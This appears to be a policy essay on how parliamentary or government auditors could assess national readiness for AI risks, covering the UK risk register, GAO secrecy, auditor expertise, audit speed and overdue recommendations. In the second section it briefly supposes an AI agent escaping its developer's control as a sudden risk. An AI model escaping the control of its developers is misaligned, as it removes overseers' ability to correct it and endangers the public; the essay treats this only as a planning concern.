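In December 2026 the Institute for Government, a British think tank, was still giving Andy Burnham's government basic advice on how to navigate the risks of AI, in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. A parliamentary committee could use this advice for an audit by turning each of the five points into a criterion and asking the responsible department for evidence.

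### AI in the risk register

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies that could hit the country. For each *acute* risk, meaning an event that happens at a particular time, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score its likelihood and impact. Departments can then plan for that scenario and rehearse their response. The 2023 edition classed AI as a *chronic* risk, one that builds up over time, and mentioned its possible effects on disinformation and economic competitiveness.

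Classifying AI as a chronic risk is reasonable for gradual job losses. It works less well for a sudden event, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control, because a chronic risk has no worst-case scenario to plan for and no score to compare with floods or pandemics. The register's scenarios for cyberattacks on the health service and the electricity grid partly fill this gap, since they cover attackers who use AI. They may not cover the speed or the number of simultaneous attacks that AI makes possible, so an auditor could ask when officials last revised the scenarios and which AI capabilities they assumed.

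Adding AI to the register would not guarantee a good estimate. When the House of Lords debated extreme risks in January 2023, a peer recalled officials saying that other governments saw the British risk assessment as a gold standard. Those officials had estimated that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, the toll was about 211,000, more than 2,000 times as high (Parallel Parliament, 2023). A document review using criteria like GAO's might well have passed their assessment, since it included a scenario, a likelihood and an impact. An auditor of AI risks therefore needs to ask for the reasoning behind the worst case, and for the views of experts who think it is too mild.

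### Secrecy, skill and speed

GAO did not name the sectors and agencies behind its findings on AI risk assessments because the information could be sensitive. This makes sense, since attackers would like to know which sector had assessed its risks least thoroughly. But it also means that a member of Congress who wants to press the worst agency has to find out which one it is. One compromise would be to publish the totals immediately, give the names to a committee in confidence, and publish the names after a year. This would give agencies time to fix the problems and a good reason to do so quickly.

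Auditors also need people who can judge technical evidence, including what a test of an AI model leaves out. Such people are scarce and well paid, and the government departments under audit are already short of them. The auditors could borrow staff from the AI Security Institute, but it is part of the government, so its staff would in effect be auditing their own employer. Borrowing staff from another country's institute would avoid that conflict of interest, much as countries have outside experts evaluate their preparations for epidemics.

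Conventional audits are too slow for much of this subject. GAO's review of the 17 assessments took ten months. At the pace that the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete would more than quadruple in that time. Auditors can reduce the problem by setting criteria that change with the threat, such as installing security fixes faster than attackers typically exploit the flaws. Inspecting ten systems every quarter would also give earlier warning than a large inspection every three years, but the results would be noisier.

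Audit findings help only if someone acts on them, and neither GAO nor the NAO can force a department to follow a recommendation. If a department can keep moving its deadline, the recommendation is never officially overdue. DHS's latest deadline for fixing its guidance is March 2027, but by the beginning of December 2026 it was already 20 months past the date it first gave. Auditors should publish both dates for every open recommendation, along with the department's reason for the change. A committee could then call in the officials responsible for the oldest recommendations, starting with those where a delay leaves the most people exposed.
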